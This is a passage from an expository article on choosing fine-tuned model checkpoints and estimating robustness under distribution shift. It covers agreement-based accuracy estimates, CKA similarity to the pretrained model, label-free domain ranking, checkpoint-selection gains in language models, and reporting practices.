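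*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* treats the gap between test-domain selection and ID selection as a measure of possible leakage. For ordinary training in DomainBed, the gap is 5.5 points on Terra Incognita and 1.4 on PACS. The paper recommends using several test domains at once, because it is usually harder to tune a model to all of them than to one.

### Agreement between models

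Two models agree on an image if they give it the same label, whether or not that label is right. Measuring agreement therefore needs no labels. Baek and colleagues (2022) used this in *Agreement-on-the-line*. They found that when models' ID and OOD accuracies fall on a line, the ID and OOD agreement rates of pairs of networks also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A team can then estimate OOD accuracy as follows:

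1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale.
3. Put each model's ID accuracy into the equation of that line.

For example, suppose the fitted line is probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.4. A model with 95% ID accuracy then has an estimated OOD accuracy of 86%, a useful warning that accuracy may fall by nine points at the new hospital. But this simple form of the method can't rank two runs that both have 95% ID accuracy, because it gives them the same estimate. A variant that also uses each model's agreement with the others could separate the two runs. Both versions depend on the linear trend, and Liang and colleagues found that agreement methods overestimate accuracy when the data contain spurious correlations.

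Another approach is to score each candidate by how often it agrees with the majority. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) do this with checkpoints from a single run. They find the most common answer to each question among the checkpoints and keep the checkpoint that matches these answers most often.

Choosing by majority agreement favours typical models, which helps only if the typical model is right. The hundred BERT runs averaged 19% accuracy on the swapped HANS sentences, so the majority answer must have been wrong on most of them. Choosing by agreement there would have favoured the runs that relied on the shortcut.

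### Similarity to the pretrained model

If fine-tuning does harm by changing what the model learned in pretraining, the checkpoints that changed most might be the most damaged. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tested this on a CLIP model fine-tuned to classify either satellite images (EuroSAT) or pet breeds. The 48 runs covered both tasks, each with full fine-tuning and LoRA at four learning rates and three seeds.

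The most accurate signal overall was centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two models' features are. Take about 200 unlabelled images from the fine-tuning task. For one layer, let X be the pretrained model's features, with one row per image and each column's mean subtracted, and let Y be the same for the fine-tuned model. The entries of K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ show how similar each pair of images looks to each model, and

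CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

The measure is 1 if the two models have the same pattern of similarities between images, and lower if fine-tuning has changed that pattern. Xia averaged the measure over the network's 12 layers.

Xia measured retention, the percentage of the pretrained model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 that remained after fine-tuning. Across the 48 runs, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.960 with retention. The correlation was already 0.959 when CKA was measured after the first of six epochs. It was 0.952 on two held-out tasks, textures and traffic signs. Signed change in attention entropy, the signal Xia had expected to work, had a correlation of only 0.361 because its direction varied with the task and the fine-tuning method.

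The practical benefit was smaller for tied candidates. Among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, a random choice would keep 41.2% of zero-shot accuracy on average, while choosing by CKA kept 50.1% and choosing by how far the model's output features had moved kept 56.9%.

The high correlation partly reflects the learning rate, which a team already knows. With full fine-tuning on EuroSAT, retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest. The 48 runs cover only 16 configurations, too few to show that CKA is better than measuring how far the weights moved. The early result may also depend on the schedule, since the median run made 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch. With a longer warm-up, measurements that early might be less informative.

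Retention also differs from robustness on the fine-tuned task, since it measures how well a pet classifier still recognises CIFAR-100 objects rather than how well it recognises pets in a new kind of photo. The two could be correlated if they depend on the same pretrained features, but Xia didn't test that. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned has a CKA of 1, so CKA is useful only for comparing candidates that already do well on the task.

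### Ranking domains without labels

Unlabelled data may be more useful for finding out where a model will fail than for choosing between models. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) ranked 15 domains by a given classifier's estimated accuracy. They trained or prompted a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers were wrong, then estimated accuracy on each domain as 1 minus the share of predicted errors.

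Tests of this approach used a classifier that detects offensive language in tweets from 15 American cities, and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. The best error predictor for the tweets, the language model Gemma-3-12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.635 with the true order of the cities. On the reviews, its average was −0.015, and the best predictor, LLaMa-3.1-8B, averaged 0.392.

Rammouz and colleagues explain this mainly by the spread of the true accuracies, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities and 1.5 points across product categories. Small errors in the estimates can reorder domains that are nearly equal. When the researchers artificially widened the differences, the ranking improved.

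The experiment did not rank checkpoints, but the same problem probably applies to them. An imperfect label-free estimate could still find a good checkpoint if runs with equal validation accuracy differ by 20 points under shift, but probably not if they differ by one point, in which case there would be little to gain anyway. A team could also use the method to decide which hospital's data to label first, which may be a better use of it than choosing a checkpoint.

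### What selection gains in language models

All these options assume that a better checkpoint exists and that it can be found with a validation set. Chang and colleagues tested the second assumption for language models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They used 60 completed runs, each with at least ten saved checkpoints, from 19 configurations that differed in model, task and training method.

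They compared three ways to choose a checkpoint: the highest accuracy on generated answers, the majority-agreement rule described above, and the lowest validation loss. They used either 32 validation examples or the full set of a little over 300, and measured accuracy on separate test questions. The table shows differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Selection rule | Gain from using the full validation set instead of 32 examples | Gain over choosing by validation loss | Gain over keeping the final checkpoint |
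|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on generated answers | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Majority agreement | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | 0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

More validation data helped, and choosing by accuracy was better than choosing by loss, but neither of the better rules clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by accuracy did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and worse in the other 10. These are differences between averages, usually over three seeds, so they don't show that selection helped or hurt in each of those configurations.

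Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on commonsense questions and 1,024 validation examples, fixing the protocol before training. Choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy gained 0.09 points over using the final checkpoint, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints scored 3.5 points apart. To see how much of the best checkpoint's advantage was real, Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scored it on both. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from choosing and measuring on the same questions.

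The test questions in this study were new but did not involve a distribution shift, so the result doesn't show that the last checkpoint is a good choice for shifted data. In Lin and Heckel's MRI runs, the last checkpoint was a poor choice. The result does suggest that picking the checkpoint that scores best on a few hundred ID examples is unlikely to help much, even on ID data.

### What to report about a fine-tuned model

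A reader can judge a claim about robustness only by knowing how the team chose the model and what it compared it with. The studies above suggest that a report should state:

- **The selection rule and the data behind it.** Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that researchers should say so openly if they selected on the test domain. The number of candidates matters too, because the best of 72 runs is likely to look better by luck than the best of three.
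- **The results of all the seeds.** A single run can't show whether a pipeline is underspecified. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, including the hyperparameter search, so that their error bars would include the luck of the search. Koh and colleagues usually trained three seeds but used ten on Camelyon17, where results varied the most.
- **Both ID and OOD accuracy.** Koh and colleagues ask for both, so that readers can tell a more robust model from one that is better in general. For comparisons between methods, checkpoints with matched ID accuracy make this easier to see.
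- **Results on more than one shift, separately.** An average can hide a hospital where the model fails, and a single test domain is easier to overfit.
- **The gain over a simple default.** Chang and colleagues recommend reporting separately what the validation data added, how the rule compares with a standard one and whether it beats the final checkpoint. They also recommend fixing the choice before looking at the test questions.

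Measuring the effect of a shift also requires a suitable baseline, because the shifted test data may simply be harder. On the satellite images, Koh and colleagues' model had a worst-region accuracy of 57.4% on held-out images from the training years and 32.8% on later ones, a drop of about 25 points. A model they trained on a mixture that included later images scored 48.6% on the later test images, so the shift itself accounts for about 16 points of the drop.

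This baseline requires labelled data from the new distribution, so a team often can't compute it before the model is in use. The team can still report which baseline it used. When an interval includes zero, as in the final column of the language-model table, Chang and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which does not mean the two checkpoints are equally good.
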